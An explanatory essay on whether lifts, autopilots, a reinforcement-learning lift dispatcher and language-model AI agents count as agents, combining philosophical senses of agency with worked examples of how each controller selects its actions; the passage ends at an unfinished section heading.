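# Agency in lifts, autopilots and AI decision systems

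## What it means to call a machine an agent

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers mostly apply the two words to people who do things on purpose, lawyers to anyone who does business on another person's behalf, and computer scientists to a wide range of programs. Technology companies have lately begun to use "AI agent" for a system that pursues a task over many steps with software tools. Such a system is usually built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Philosophers dispute whether these systems really act. Whether they are anything new is also open to dispute, because machines have long run with nobody steering them, such as lifts that carry people to the right floor and autopilots that hold an aircraft at its altitude.

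### The argument from the lift

A compact version of the doubt about novelty comes from an anonymous, undated thread on the discussion site Lemmy, *so you’re saying that machines can never be responsible for anything?* The commenter points out that a lift takes its passengers to the correct destination without human intervention. Somebody has to press the button, but the machine does the rest. How, the commenter asks, is that different from a computer system making decisions? Written out in steps, with the unstated one supplied, the argument runs roughly like this:

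1. A lift finds its way to the right floor without human intervention.
2. Whatever does a task like that without human intervention has agency.
3. So a lift has agency.
4. A computer that makes decisions also works without human intervention, so its agency is nothing new.

People who distinguish the lift from the computer usually give one of two reasons, and both appear in the thread. The first is that AI is too unpredictable to rely on as people rely on a lift, because its outputs depend partly on chance. The second is that humans answer for a lift's errors, whereas AI companies, according to the thread, do all they can to avoid liability for what their machines produce.

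The reply about liability is much older than current AI. *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (Wein, 1992) discusses washing machines that swallow coins and utility computers that miscalculate bills, and observes that the people wronged look for the human responsible. Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* discusses a page, reputedly from a 1979 IBM training course, that gives the title sentence as the reason a computer must never make a management decision. IBM's archivists could not find the original. Someone could accept both replies and still think that a lift has agency, because the replies concern how far people can trust the machine and who is liable when it fails.

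### Five senses of "agent"

How much the argument proves depends on what "agent" means in it. People use the word in at least five senses, and a lift is an agent in only some of them.

In the weakest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change. Schlosser (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, remarks that agency in this broad sense is "virtually everywhere", and his *Notes to Agency* trace the earliest English use of "agent" to an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, defend this usage as literally correct. They argue that acid that dissolves a lump of zinc is an agent because it has the power to make the zinc dissolve and exercises it. The philosopher Richard Taylor had objected that it is never *up to* the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman answer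 that this shows only that acid cannot choose, and that agents who can choose are one special kind among others. A lift is an agent in this sense, since it raises its passengers. But it would still be one if it took every passenger to the wrong floor, so the commenter can hardly have meant this sense.

The commenter was impressed that the lift gets people where they asked to go. That makes it look like a *goal-directed system*, one whose behaviour tends towards a particular outcome and varies with circumstances so as to reach it. A lift called to the fifth floor will go up from the second or down from the ninth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* similarly distinguishes a fire, which is active when it burns a log, from ants building a nest, which act in a sense that the fire does not.

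It is less clear whether machines count as agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, learning and autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little of any of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and turns itself on when dust builds up has more, enough in their view to give it "some title to being an agent". An ordinary lift, which learns no map, would presumably fall between the two. Other philosophers require much more even for minimal agency, the least a system must have to count as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account Schlosser describes, require the simplest agent to keep itself in existence through its own metabolism, a condition that bacteria meet but lifts do not.

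Most philosophers of action have focused on a more demanding notion, the *intentional agent*, which acts for reasons. On what Schlosser calls the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action when mental states such as a desire and a belief cause it in the right way and also make sense of it from the agent's point of view. This theory owes most to Donald Davidson's work from the 1960s on. For example, a passenger wants to reach a dentist on the fifth floor and believes that pressing the lift button will get her there, and this desire and belief together cause her to press it. If the noise of the motor wakes a caretaker, waking him is also something she did, though unintentionally, because it resulted from something she did intentionally.

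To be an intentional agent, the lift would need states of its own that function as the passenger's desire and belief do. It does store the number of the floor she asked for. Philosophers disagree about whether anything so simple could be a desire, and about whether having desires requires more than behaving in ways that people can better predict by attributing desires.

A *moral agent* is one that others can rightly hold responsible, praise or blame. This seems to take more than acting on purpose. A toddler may drop a set of keys down a lift shaft on purpose, but few people would blame her as they would an adult. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium at which the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel, drawing on P. F. Strawson, described the missing element as answerability. On this account, ordinary social life depends on treating other people as able to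 explain themselves and apologise. A passenger stuck between floors may swear at the lift, but she does not expect it to be sorry, and she complains to the building's owner or the maintenance firm.

In law, an *agent* is somebody who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent acts for a seller. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law. An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, assents to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents to do so. A lift works on its passenger's behalf, and the passenger in a sense controls it with the buttons, but it is not a legal agent because it is not a person and does not consent. On the wording of that definition, an AI agent is not a legal agent either. Kolt still draws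 on agency law because people who delegate their shopping or flight bookings to an AI agent meet problems that principals have long had with human agents. The agent may know things that the principal does not, or the limits of its authority may be vague.

The argument from the lift goes wrong by moving from goal-directedness to moral agency without justifying the step. The lift is a goal-directed system because it reaches the right floor without anyone steering it. But the thread's title is a question about responsibility, which is a matter of moral agency. Linking the two requires a further premise, something like *whatever reaches a goal without human help can rightly take the blame when it fails*. Nobody in the thread defends such a premise, and since hardly anyone blames lifts, the lift is an awkward example to support it.

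People can make the same mistake in reverse by concluding that a lift is not an agent of any kind because nobody blames it. The absence of blame may be a reason to deny that a lift is a moral agent, but it doesn't show that a lift isn't goal-directed. The claim that AI is nothing new also needs more support. An AI decision system is a learned system whose outputs settle or strongly shape what is done, such as one that scores loan applications. Even if such a system and a lift are both goal-directed, they might still differ in ways that matter.

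### Automatic and autonomous

The commenter says that lifts navigate "automatically" and then calls them "autonomous". The words have similar meanings in everyday speech, but it helps to distinguish them. A machine is *automatic* if it runs without moment-to-moment human control, as lifts, autopilots and washing machines do.

In one of its two meanings, the one engineers use, "autonomous" describes a system that operates without human intervention. This is close to "automatic" but allows for degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define an AI agent's autonomy as its capacity to perform actions without external direction or control. They adapt their scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale for cars, which starts with a car whose driver does everything. The lowest level of their own scale is a system that can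 act only as its principal dictates.

Another participant in the Lemmy thread objected that lifts still need somebody to press a floor button. On a graded view, this is a fair point about how much autonomy a lift has, but it does not show that the lift has none. It also applies to much newer machines. Chai and Railton note that the passenger in a driverless taxi specifies the destination and leaves the driving to the car. The lift and the taxi differ in how much they have to work out between the request and the arrival. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish systems that merely execute a predefined workflow from systems that act independently, and a conventional lift surely belongs in the first group. Kolt draws the same distinction by comparing language models that produce text on request to "copilots" and AI agents that carry out a task by themselves to "autopilots". The metaphor is slightly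 confusing here because a real autopilot is one of the old machines to which sceptics compare AI.

Philosophers usually take autonomy to mean being governed by one's own aims or reasons. According to Schlosser, Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also wish not to want it. Michael Bratman added that people adopt policies about which of their desires to count as reasons, and that these policies have the authority to settle where they stand. A lift could run untouched for twenty years and be highly autonomous in the engineer's sense, which is freedom from external control, without being any closer to autonomy in the philosopher's sense. A prisoner whose guards dictate his every movement has almost no freedom from external control, but his aims may still be his own.

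At the symposium that Facal reports, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that current AI systems differ from agents in the philosophical sense because people assign their goals, even though the systems adapt to their surroundings. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose own goals depend a good deal on biology and upbringing.

### Why computer scientists use the word so freely

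Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A lift qualifies because it detects button presses and the position of the car, and acts through a motor and doors. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) complains that Russell and Norvig never defend the premise that artificial systems are agents. He finds this odd because AI researchers are far more cautious about crediting their systems with intelligence or understanding.

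The definition of an agent is loose for a practical reason. AI designers need a name for the system they are designing, to distinguish it from its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and adjusts to gain more reward, "agent" means the learner and "environment" means whatever it interacts with. The definition has to cover both programs that react by fixed rules and programs that plan ahead, so that researchers can compare them. It would be of little use to them if they first had to settle whether a program has beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also state that their account does not require human-like mental states.

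Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a narrower definition than the textbook's, so that not every program would count as an agent. They defined an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". This doesn't help much in classifying a lift, because it is about as hard to say whether a lift has its own agenda as whether it is an agent.

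Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions, including one by Shavit and colleagues (2023) in which an agentic system contributes to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. This excludes a lift whose engineers wrote down all its responses. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2023) propose testing whether a system is an agent by asking, roughly, whether it would adapt its policy (its mapping from situations to actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If a mechanic crossed a lift's wires so that the command for "up" lowered the car, a controller with fixed rules would keep sending the same command, so it is not an agent by this test.

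Philosophers began with healthy adult humans and asked what separates the things a person does, such as raising her arm to wave, from the things that merely happen to her, such as her arm rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain. Wong calls this the problem of action, and distinguishes it from the problem of agenthood, which is whether a given system can act at all. Nobody doubted that adult humans can act, so philosophers seldom had to address the problem of agenthood until they turned to infants, animals and machines. Their conditions on agency are strict partly because the adult humans they started with could meet them.

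The two vocabularies are connected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the philosophical idea that agency requires rational deliberation influenced some AI researchers of the 1990s, who tried to build systems that reason about goals. But a speaker who switches between the vocabularies without saying so can seem to have shown much more than she has. According to Wong, sceptics hear all talk of AI doing things as a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains. Tegan Maharaj, a computer scientist at the symposium in Facal's report, saw much of the disagreement as a problem of translation, and asked researchers to state what they mean by "agency" each time they use the word. Clearer definitions would not resolve every disagreement, however. Anandi Hattiangadi, speaking at the same event, denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense, because in her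 view they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

### Agency and responsibility

Whether a machine is an agent and who is responsible for what it does are separate questions. If Alvarez and Hyman are right, acid is an agent, but it is not responsible for anything. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, points out that people can be responsible for effects when nothing they did, or failed to do, was intentional. Her examples include negligence and strict liability, which does not depend on fault. A building owner who forgets to have the lift inspected may be responsible for an injury he never meant to cause, and we can reach that verdict without deciding whether the lift is an agent.

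Someone who wants to blame the machine itself has to show that it is the kind of agent that can deserve blame, so the stricter senses of "agent" matter a great deal here. Facal reports Sebo's view that responsibility is more closely tied to intentional agency, and to the capacity to revise one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons, than to goal-directed behaviour alone.

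## How a lift, an autopilot and an AI system select their actions

Whether a machine meets any of the stricter definitions of "agent" depends partly on how it turns inputs into actions. People arguing about lifts and AI often skip this step. They describe only the input and the result, such as a pressed button and the right floor, or a typed request and a finished task, which makes the two cases look alike.

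A machine's controller is the part that selects its next action. An ordinary lift or autopilot has a rule-based controller, whose responses people wrote down in advance. A learned system gets its policy from training, although people decide a good deal about it before training starts.

### A lift under collective control

Early lifts had an operator in the car, who used a lever to set its speed and direction and needed some skill to stop level with the landing. Deciding which of several lifts should answer each call was also a skilled human job until engineers automated it with fairly simple rules drawn from experience and common sense, as Peters (2014) recounts in *Elevator Dispatching*. Barney's *The History of Lift Traffic Control* says that the fully automatic push button made these people redundant. The first automatic controllers contained no computer, so their designers built the rules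 out of relays, which are electrically operated switches. Barney thinks the results were remarkably sophisticated.

The most basic push-button lift handles one request at a time, and pressing a landing button while it is busy has no effect. Barney considers this type suitable only for light traffic and no more than four floors. Most single lifts use *collective control*, in which the controller stores every call and answers them in floor order, regardless of the order in which they were made. Calls made inside the car are *car calls*, and calls made from a landing are *hall calls*. In the usual version, each landing has an "up" and a "down" button, and a moving car stops only for hall calls in its own direction. It reverses once it has answered all the calls ahead of it. An American patent from the relay era, *Elevator controller*, sets out essentially this rule.

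In an invented example, a lift car is at floor 3, going up. Passengers have pressed 5 and 8. People on the landings have pressed "up" at 6, "down" at 4 and "up" at 2. If no new calls come in, the car stops at 5, 6, 8, 4 and 2. It passes floor 4 at first because the person there wants to go down. At floor 8 it has no calls above it, so it reverses, picks up the person at 4 and carries on to 2, where somebody is waiting to go up.

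In a real building, people who board the lift would add new calls by pressing buttons. If the passenger from floor 4 presses 1, the car passes floor 2 on the way down, lets her out at 1, and collects the person at 2 on its way back up.

To do all this, the controller needs only the car's position, its direction and the stored calls. If the car at floor 3 were going *down* instead, the same calls would make it stop at 2, 5, 6, 8 and 4. Some lifts have only one button on each landing, and Barney points out that such a lift will stop on its way up for somebody who wants to go down. In the example, it would make a useless first stop at 4.

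A lift's policy can be short. *Effective attractive and repulsive interactions behind lift synchronization* (2026) uses a computer model of two lifts in which every passenger is travelling to the ground floor and each waiting group calls the lift that should arrive first. A lift goes up if it is empty, is not already descending and has a call above it. It goes down if it has passengers, or if its only calls are below. Otherwise it rests. As its title suggests, the paper studies how lifts with rules like these fall into step with each other, which Peters calls bunching and compares to what happens with buses. Engineers don't write bunching into the rules, so even a rule-based system can behave in ways its designers did not specify.

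Collective control also reflects engineers' judgement about what passengers will tolerate. Peters observes that when two people are waiting on the same landing, one to go up and the other to go down, the car could sometimes save a stop by taking both at once. One of them would travel the wrong way first, however, which lift engineers generally consider unacceptable. Engineers wrote the rule knowing that passengers dislike this, which the lift has no means of discovering.

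Separate safety devices can override the controller. The EU's lifts directive (2014) requires an interlock that prevents the car from starting, "whether or not deliberately activated", unless all the landing doors are shut and locked. If a landing door on floor 7 is ajar, the car will not start, even if the controller has selected floor 5 as the next stop. The car's movements must also depend on safety devices in a separate electrical circuit. Another device must be able to stop a fully loaded car from falling, independently of whatever the car hangs from.

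The American engineering society ASME (2004) had similar requirements in its safety code for hydraulic lifts, which use oil pressure to raise the car. An open door contact or emergency stop switch had to stop anything from moving the car except the device that keeps it level when parked. The code also prohibited designs in which a circuit must close to cut the power and stop the car, so a broken wire should stop the lift rather than leave it running. If the oil ran low, the car had to go to the lowest landing, open its doors and shut down until somebody reset it by hand.

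The levelling device works differently from the rest of the lift. A parked hydraulic car can sink as oil leaks or cools. ASME's code requires the device to detect the change and keep the car within 25 millimetres of the landing. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a machine measures the effect of its output and uses that measurement to correct its next output.

### An autopilot holding altitude

An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude with a more elaborate feedback loop. It measures height, normally from the pressure of the outside air, and subtracts the result from the altitude that the crew has selected. The difference is the *error*. The simplest way to use it is *proportional control*, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error:

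commanded climb rate = gain × (target height − measured height)

Engineers choose the multiple, or *gain*. In a simplified example, the target is 10,000 feet, the height is 9,900 feet and the gain is 5 feet per minute for every foot of error. The controller updates its command every 0.1 minutes, and the aircraft reaches each new climb rate instantly. Real autopilots update far more often, and real aircraft respond more slowly.

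| Time (minutes) | Height (ft) | Error (ft) | Commanded climb (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 9,950 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 9,975 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 9,987.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

The error halves at each update, so the aircraft approaches 10,000 feet quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The heights it passes through follow from one line of arithmetic and the way the aircraft responds, not from a list written in advance.

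It also depends heavily on the gain. With a gain of 20 in the same example, the first command would be 2,000 feet per minute, which would take the aircraft to 10,100 feet. The next command would bring it back to 9,900 feet, and it would keep swinging between the two. With any higher gain, the swings would grow. The aircraft never settles at these gains, even though the rule's form and target are the same, so choosing such numbers is a large part of an autopilot designer's work.

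Proportional control cannot fully correct for a steady disturbance. Suppose the aircraft flies into air that is sinking at 100 feet per minute. To stay level, it must climb through that air at 100 feet per minute, but the controller commands a climb only when the aircraft is below its target altitude. With a gain of 5, the aircraft settles 20 feet too low, because a 20-foot error produces a command of 100 feet per minute. It stays there as long as the air keeps sinking.

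Engineers deal with this by adding *integral control*, which responds to error accumulated over time:

commanded climb rate = gain × error + second gain × accumulated error

As long as the aircraft is too low, the accumulated error keeps growing, and the commanded climb grows with it. The height stops changing only when the accumulated part alone supplies the whole 100 feet per minute and the current error is zero. An integral controller has a memory of sorts, a running total that reflects what has happened since the total was last at zero. If the aircraft cannot climb any faster, the total may build up so much that the aircraft later overshoots its target, so designers cap it.

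In a real aircraft, several such loops are nested. The altitude loop produces a climb rate, a second loop converts that into a nose-up or nose-down angle, and a third moves the control surfaces on the tail to reach that angle. Each loop compares a measurement with a target, which in the altitude loop is the altitude the crew entered. The formula has no term for terrain, so a mountain ahead does not change its output. Aircraft have separate systems to warn of terrain.

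An autopilot has many *modes*, and the mode determines which quantity the controller adjusts toward a target, such as height in altitude-hold mode or the rate of climb or descent in vertical-speed mode. If a crew climbing to 10,000 feet selects a climb rate, the autopilot switches automatically as the aircraft nears the selected altitude, first to a mode that levels it off and then to altitude hold. Engineers wrote the conditions for these switches, but the switches have sometimes surprised pilots.

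Designers also limit what the autopilot may do, such as how steeply it can make the aircraft bank or climb. It disconnects when a pilot presses the disconnect button or, on many types, pushes hard enough on the controls. It may also disconnect if its sensors disagree or if turbulence throws the aircraft beyond a set angle. A warning then alerts the crew that they are flying by hand. Safety devices can usually stop a lift when something goes wrong, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers had to rely on somebody being there to take over.

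### A lift dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning

Collective control governs how one car answers its own calls. In a building with several lifts, a *dispatcher* also assigns each hall call to a car. Conventional dispatchers use rules. Peters gives an example with three cars whose estimated times of arrival at a call are 25, 10 and 5 seconds. The 5-second car would normally get the call, but some systems subtract a bonus from the time of a car that is already due to stop at that floor. If the 10-second car qualifies for a 10-second bonus, its score falls to zero and it gets the call instead. The passenger waits longer, but the lifts make one fewer stop.

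Good dispatching rules are hard to find because there are so many ways to allocate calls. With four lifts and five hall calls, there are already 1,024. Barney argues that once engineers have removed the obvious inefficiencies, they can improve one quantity only by worsening another, so a shorter wait for one passenger means a longer wait for someone else.

Reinforcement learning offers a way to find a policy without writing it. A common method is *Q-learning*. The controller keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as it can. Rewards further in the future count for less. To select an action, it compares the estimates for the available actions and takes the highest. After each action it corrects the estimate:

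new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward received, γ (the discount) reduces the weight of later rewards, and α (the learning rate) sets how far each update moves the estimate.

In an example round with invented numbers, somebody calls a lift at floor 7. The dispatcher's estimate is −40 for sending car B and −36 for sending car C. The numbers are negative because the rewards are mostly penalties for keeping people waiting. The dispatcher would normally send C, but during training it selects some actions at random, and this time it sends B. The reward that follows is −10, and the best estimate in the next situation is −20. With a discount of 0.9, the bracket begins with −10 + 0.9 × (−20), which is −28, so the old estimate of −40 was too low by 12. With a learning rate of 0.5, the dispatcher corrects half of that, and the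 new estimate for sending B is −34. This is higher than the estimate for C, so the dispatcher will normally send B the next time the same situation comes up.

The dispatcher received only a number that made one of its estimates slightly more accurate, and training consists of millions of such corrections. In supervised learning, somebody would have had to work out first that B was the better choice, because training supplies the correct output for each example.

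If the problem is small enough, the estimates fit in a table with one entry for each situation and action. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, applies Q-learning with a table to a single simulated lift that takes employees down to the ground floor. But in larger problems, there are soon too many situations for a table.

In the 1990s, Crites and Barto worked on a larger version in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a 10-storey building with four cars during the afternoon rush to leave. They conservatively estimated that there were more than 10²² possible combinations of button states and car positions. They replaced the table with small neural networks, programs whose many adjustable numbers turn inputs into outputs, so that experience in one situation could affect the estimates for similar ones. Each network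 had 47 inputs, such as how long each "down" button had been lit and roughly where the other cars were. Its two outputs were the estimates for stopping at the next floor and for continuing past it.

There were only two outputs because Crites and Barto had ruled out nearly every other action. A car could not pass a floor where one of its passengers wanted to get out, and it could not turn round until it had answered all the car calls ahead of it. Both rules come from collective control. They added further rules from their own knowledge of the problem, such as that a car could not stop to pick up passengers at a floor where another car was already standing. They also defined success as a low sum of squared waiting times. Under that measure, one wait of 60 seconds counts as much as four waits of 30 seconds, so the training penalised long waits heavily.

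The networks trained on 60,000 hours of simulated lift traffic, which took four days on a workstation of the time. Crites and Barto tried one version in which the four cars shared a network and another in which each had its own. They compared both with several existing methods. The table gives average waiting times in seconds for some of them.

| Method | Downward traffic only | Some upward traffic | Twice as much upward traffic |
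|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that divides the building into sectors | 21.4 | 27.3 | 30.3 |
| Search for the assignment with the lowest load | 16.0 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| Search for the fastest way to clear all waiting passengers | 15.1 | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Learned, shared network | 14.8 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| Learned, separate networks | 14.7 | 16.9 | 18.8 |

The learned dispatchers did much better than the sector rule, which resembled what many real lifts used. When all the traffic was downward, their lead over the best rival was under half a second, but that rival used information about queue lengths that a real lift would not have had. With some upward traffic, at least 1.4 per cent of their passengers waited over a minute, compared with 0.5 per cent under the load-based search. They had trained only on downward traffic, so it is still impressive that they coped with upward traffic at all.

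*Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Crites and Barto, 1998) describes this work at greater length. The word "agents" in the title has the loose sense used in computer science.

A more recent learned dispatcher retains much of the older technology. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, simulated the six lifts and 15 floors of a building at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, using button presses recorded there in June 2023. Their dispatcher acts only when somebody makes a new hall call. It receives 28 numbers, including the floor and direction of the call, the time of day, and the position, speed and load of each lift. They also include a busyness score for each lift, taken from the rule-based method that the dispatcher was meant to outperform. The dispatcher then sends one, two or three lifts,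 which gives it 41 options. Each lift answers its calls in collective fashion, without using the neural network.

Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet set the rewards by hand. Every tenth of a second, the dispatcher lost 0.01 points for each passenger waiting or travelling and 0.01 points for each lift in motion. It gained 2 points when a passenger boarded and 2 more when the passenger arrived, and it lost 10 when a full lift stopped for a call. The dispatcher therefore lost 6 points for each minute of a passenger's time and the same for each minute a lift was moving. This balance between people's time and electricity came from the researchers' choice of weights rather than from training, and they note that a different balance would require changing the weights and training the system again.

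In the simulation, the learned dispatcher saved about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10 per cent, compared with a rule-based method that many lifts still use, but it used more energy. When the researchers limited it to sending one lift per call, it was only slightly better than the rule-based method, with similar waiting times and energy use. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from sending two lifts to the same call, which the rule-based method could not do. A fairer test of the learning itself might give the rule-based method that option too.

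The dispatcher learned to send fewer lifts per call when the building was busier, although nobody had written this down. It sent fewer at lunchtime, the busiest period, and fewer still when the researchers raised traffic to one and a half times or twice the training level. This makes sense because a second lift sent to one call is not free for the next. The dispatcher kept its advantage in waiting times at these higher traffic levels.

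None of these dispatchers was running a real building. Well before this study, Peters warned that improvements are easy to demonstrate in simulation, where passengers behave as programmed. Real passengers press both the up and down buttons and hold the doors. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet accept that their system would need additional rules for fires and out-of-service lifts.

The dispatcher had stopped learning by the final tests, in which the researchers ran the version that had done best in validation. It mapped 28 numbers to a choice of lifts, and the same inputs would always produce the same choice. Anyone who holds that learning makes a machine an agent has to decide whether a machine that has stopped learning still qualifies.

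### An AI agent built on a language model

An AI agent's tools determine what it can do and what it can find out, as Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. A tool is anything the language model's output can trigger, such as a web search, a calculator or a program that sends email. The model itself only produces text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, an ordinary program picks one, often partly at random, and the process repeats with the new piece added.

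To make this into an agent, developers put the model inside a loop:

1. The surrounding program assembles a text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads this text and produces more. The new text may be an answer to the user, or a request for a tool in a format that the program can recognise.
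3. If it is a request for a tool, the program checks whether the system has permission to use it, and runs it.
4. The program adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step. It stops when the model produces a final answer, or when it reaches a limit on time, cost or the number of steps.

For example, a building manager might ask an AI agent to book a repair before Friday for a lift that keeps stopping short of floor 6. The model's first output might be a request to search the maintenance log. The result contains the name of the firm that fixed a similar fault last year, and the next output is a request to check that firm's calendar. The firm has nothing free until Monday. The model could now reasonably output either a request to look up a second firm or a question to the manager about whether Monday would do. In a conventional program, a programmer would have written a rule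 for a full calendar, but here the choice depends on the model's training and on all the text up to that point.

This is again a feedback loop, since the result of each step affects the next. An autopilot can calculate its exact error by subtracting the aircraft's height from the target height, but an AI agent has no such measure of how far it is from a sensible repair booking. It has to rely on what its tools return, which may not show that an earlier step went wrong. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) illustrates the danger with a system that gets each step right nine times in ten, and so has only about a 66 per cent chance of getting four steps right in a row. The calculation assumes that the system never corrects a mistake, so it is too pessimistic for a loop that works well. It also leaves out the fact that a loop can build on a mistake.

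Training produced the model's policy in stages. The model first learned from large amounts of text, and developers then adjusted it using people's judgements of its answers and often reinforcement learning on tasks. Its parameters, the internal numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while it works on the manager's request, but its responses change with the text in front of it. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation and contrast it with robotic grippers that update their own parameters when a grasp fails.

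An AI agent, unusually, receives its goal as a sentence. An autopilot's target is a number in a formula. The Amsterdam dispatcher's goal was built into the rewards used to train it, and nobody could change it afterwards without retraining. The request to repair a lift by Friday was not part of the language model's training, so the model has to work out suitable steps from its general training in how such sentences are followed up. The same model can therefore book a repair in the morning and check invoices in the afternoon, but it has to fill in a great deal when a request is vague.

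People can restrict an AI agent in two ways. They can give it an instruction, such as "never spend more than £500 without asking", which makes overspending less likely but does not rule it out. Or they can build the restriction into the surrounding program, so that it blocks any payment over £500 until the manager approves it. Like a lift's door interlock, the second method works whatever the controller selects. It is easier to apply to narrow tools than to broad ones. A tool that only reads a calendar can do little else, but developers can hardly list in advance everything a system might do if it can write and run its own programs.

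Larger systems link several of these loops, with one model handing parts of a task to others. Benthall and Clark are skeptical of calling each part an agent. They compare the arrangement to splitting a long program into subroutines, and deny that it creates any difference in motivation or responsibility.

The table sets out who fixed the goal, the policy and the range of actions for each of the four controllers.

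| Controller | Who fixed the goal? | Who or what fixed the policy? | Who fixed the range of actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift under collective control | Engineers decided that it should answer all calls; passengers choose the floors | Engineers wrote the rules | Engineers, with safety devices that can block any movement |
| Autopilot holding altitude | The crew selects the mode and the altitude | Engineers wrote the formulas and chose the gains | Engineers set the limits on commands and the conditions for disconnecting |
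| Amsterdam lift dispatcher | Researchers set the rewards; passengers make the calls | Training set the network's numbers; researchers chose its inputs, its design and the training method | Researchers allowed it to send one, two or three of six lifts |
| AI agent built on a language model | The user states the task; developers add standing instructions | Training set the model's numbers; developers chose the data, the feedback and the surrounding program | Developers and the organisation using the system choose the tools and permissions; a user may have to approve some steps |

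## The view that lifts and autopilots are simple agents

People who count lifts and autopilots as agents claim that a lift pursues a goal in something like the way a simple animal does, and that it differs from a person in degree. They do not usually claim that these machines are conscious or deserve blame. The view has a long history in engineering and philosophy, and its best versions have exact criteria for what a machine must do to count as an agent.

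### Purpose as feedback

Many scientists once distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. A lift's arrival at the fifth floor, for example, cannot cause it to leave the second. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose in a way that avoids this problem. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but the essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

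Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by how a thing's outputs relate to its inputs, and ignore what the thing is made of. Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, which excludes the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. They admit that this is vague and make it more precise with negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, and a gun serves its owner's purposes but can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose built into its operation, because the target's position affects where it steers.

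An autopilot holding altitude easily counts as a simple agent on this view, because its altitude error determines its next command. The levelling device on a hydraulic lift qualifies for the same reason. It is less clear whether the lift's choice of its next floor qualifies, because a controller using collective control applies a rule and does not measure an error. A defender of the view could reply that unanswered calls are a kind of error, which the lift reduces until none are left.

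Some of the essay's evidence comes from medicine. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may have no tremor at rest. But when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings further and further from side to side as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that corrects its errors too strongly fails in the same way, as an autopilot does when its gain is too high. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. If they were right, the resemblance is more than an analogy, because the same account explains both failures.

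"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. A simple altitude-hold loop ranks with the amoeba. An autopilot that starts to level off earlier when the aircraft is climbing faster is predicting the aircraft's path, so it ranks a little higher. On this account, human beings may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

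Taylor, in the critical reply *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues "highly original and provocative". A familiar difficulty for their definition of purpose is that people often pursue things that do not exist. A patient who searches a four-storey building for a dentist on the fifth floor has a purpose, although no dentist is there to send back signals. The definition can cover this case if the goal may be something stored inside the system. An autopilot already works that way, since it compares its height with a number that the crew entered and receives no signal from anything at 10,000 feet. But purpose then depends on what a system represents, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to leave out.

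### Adding conditions: Franklin and Graesser

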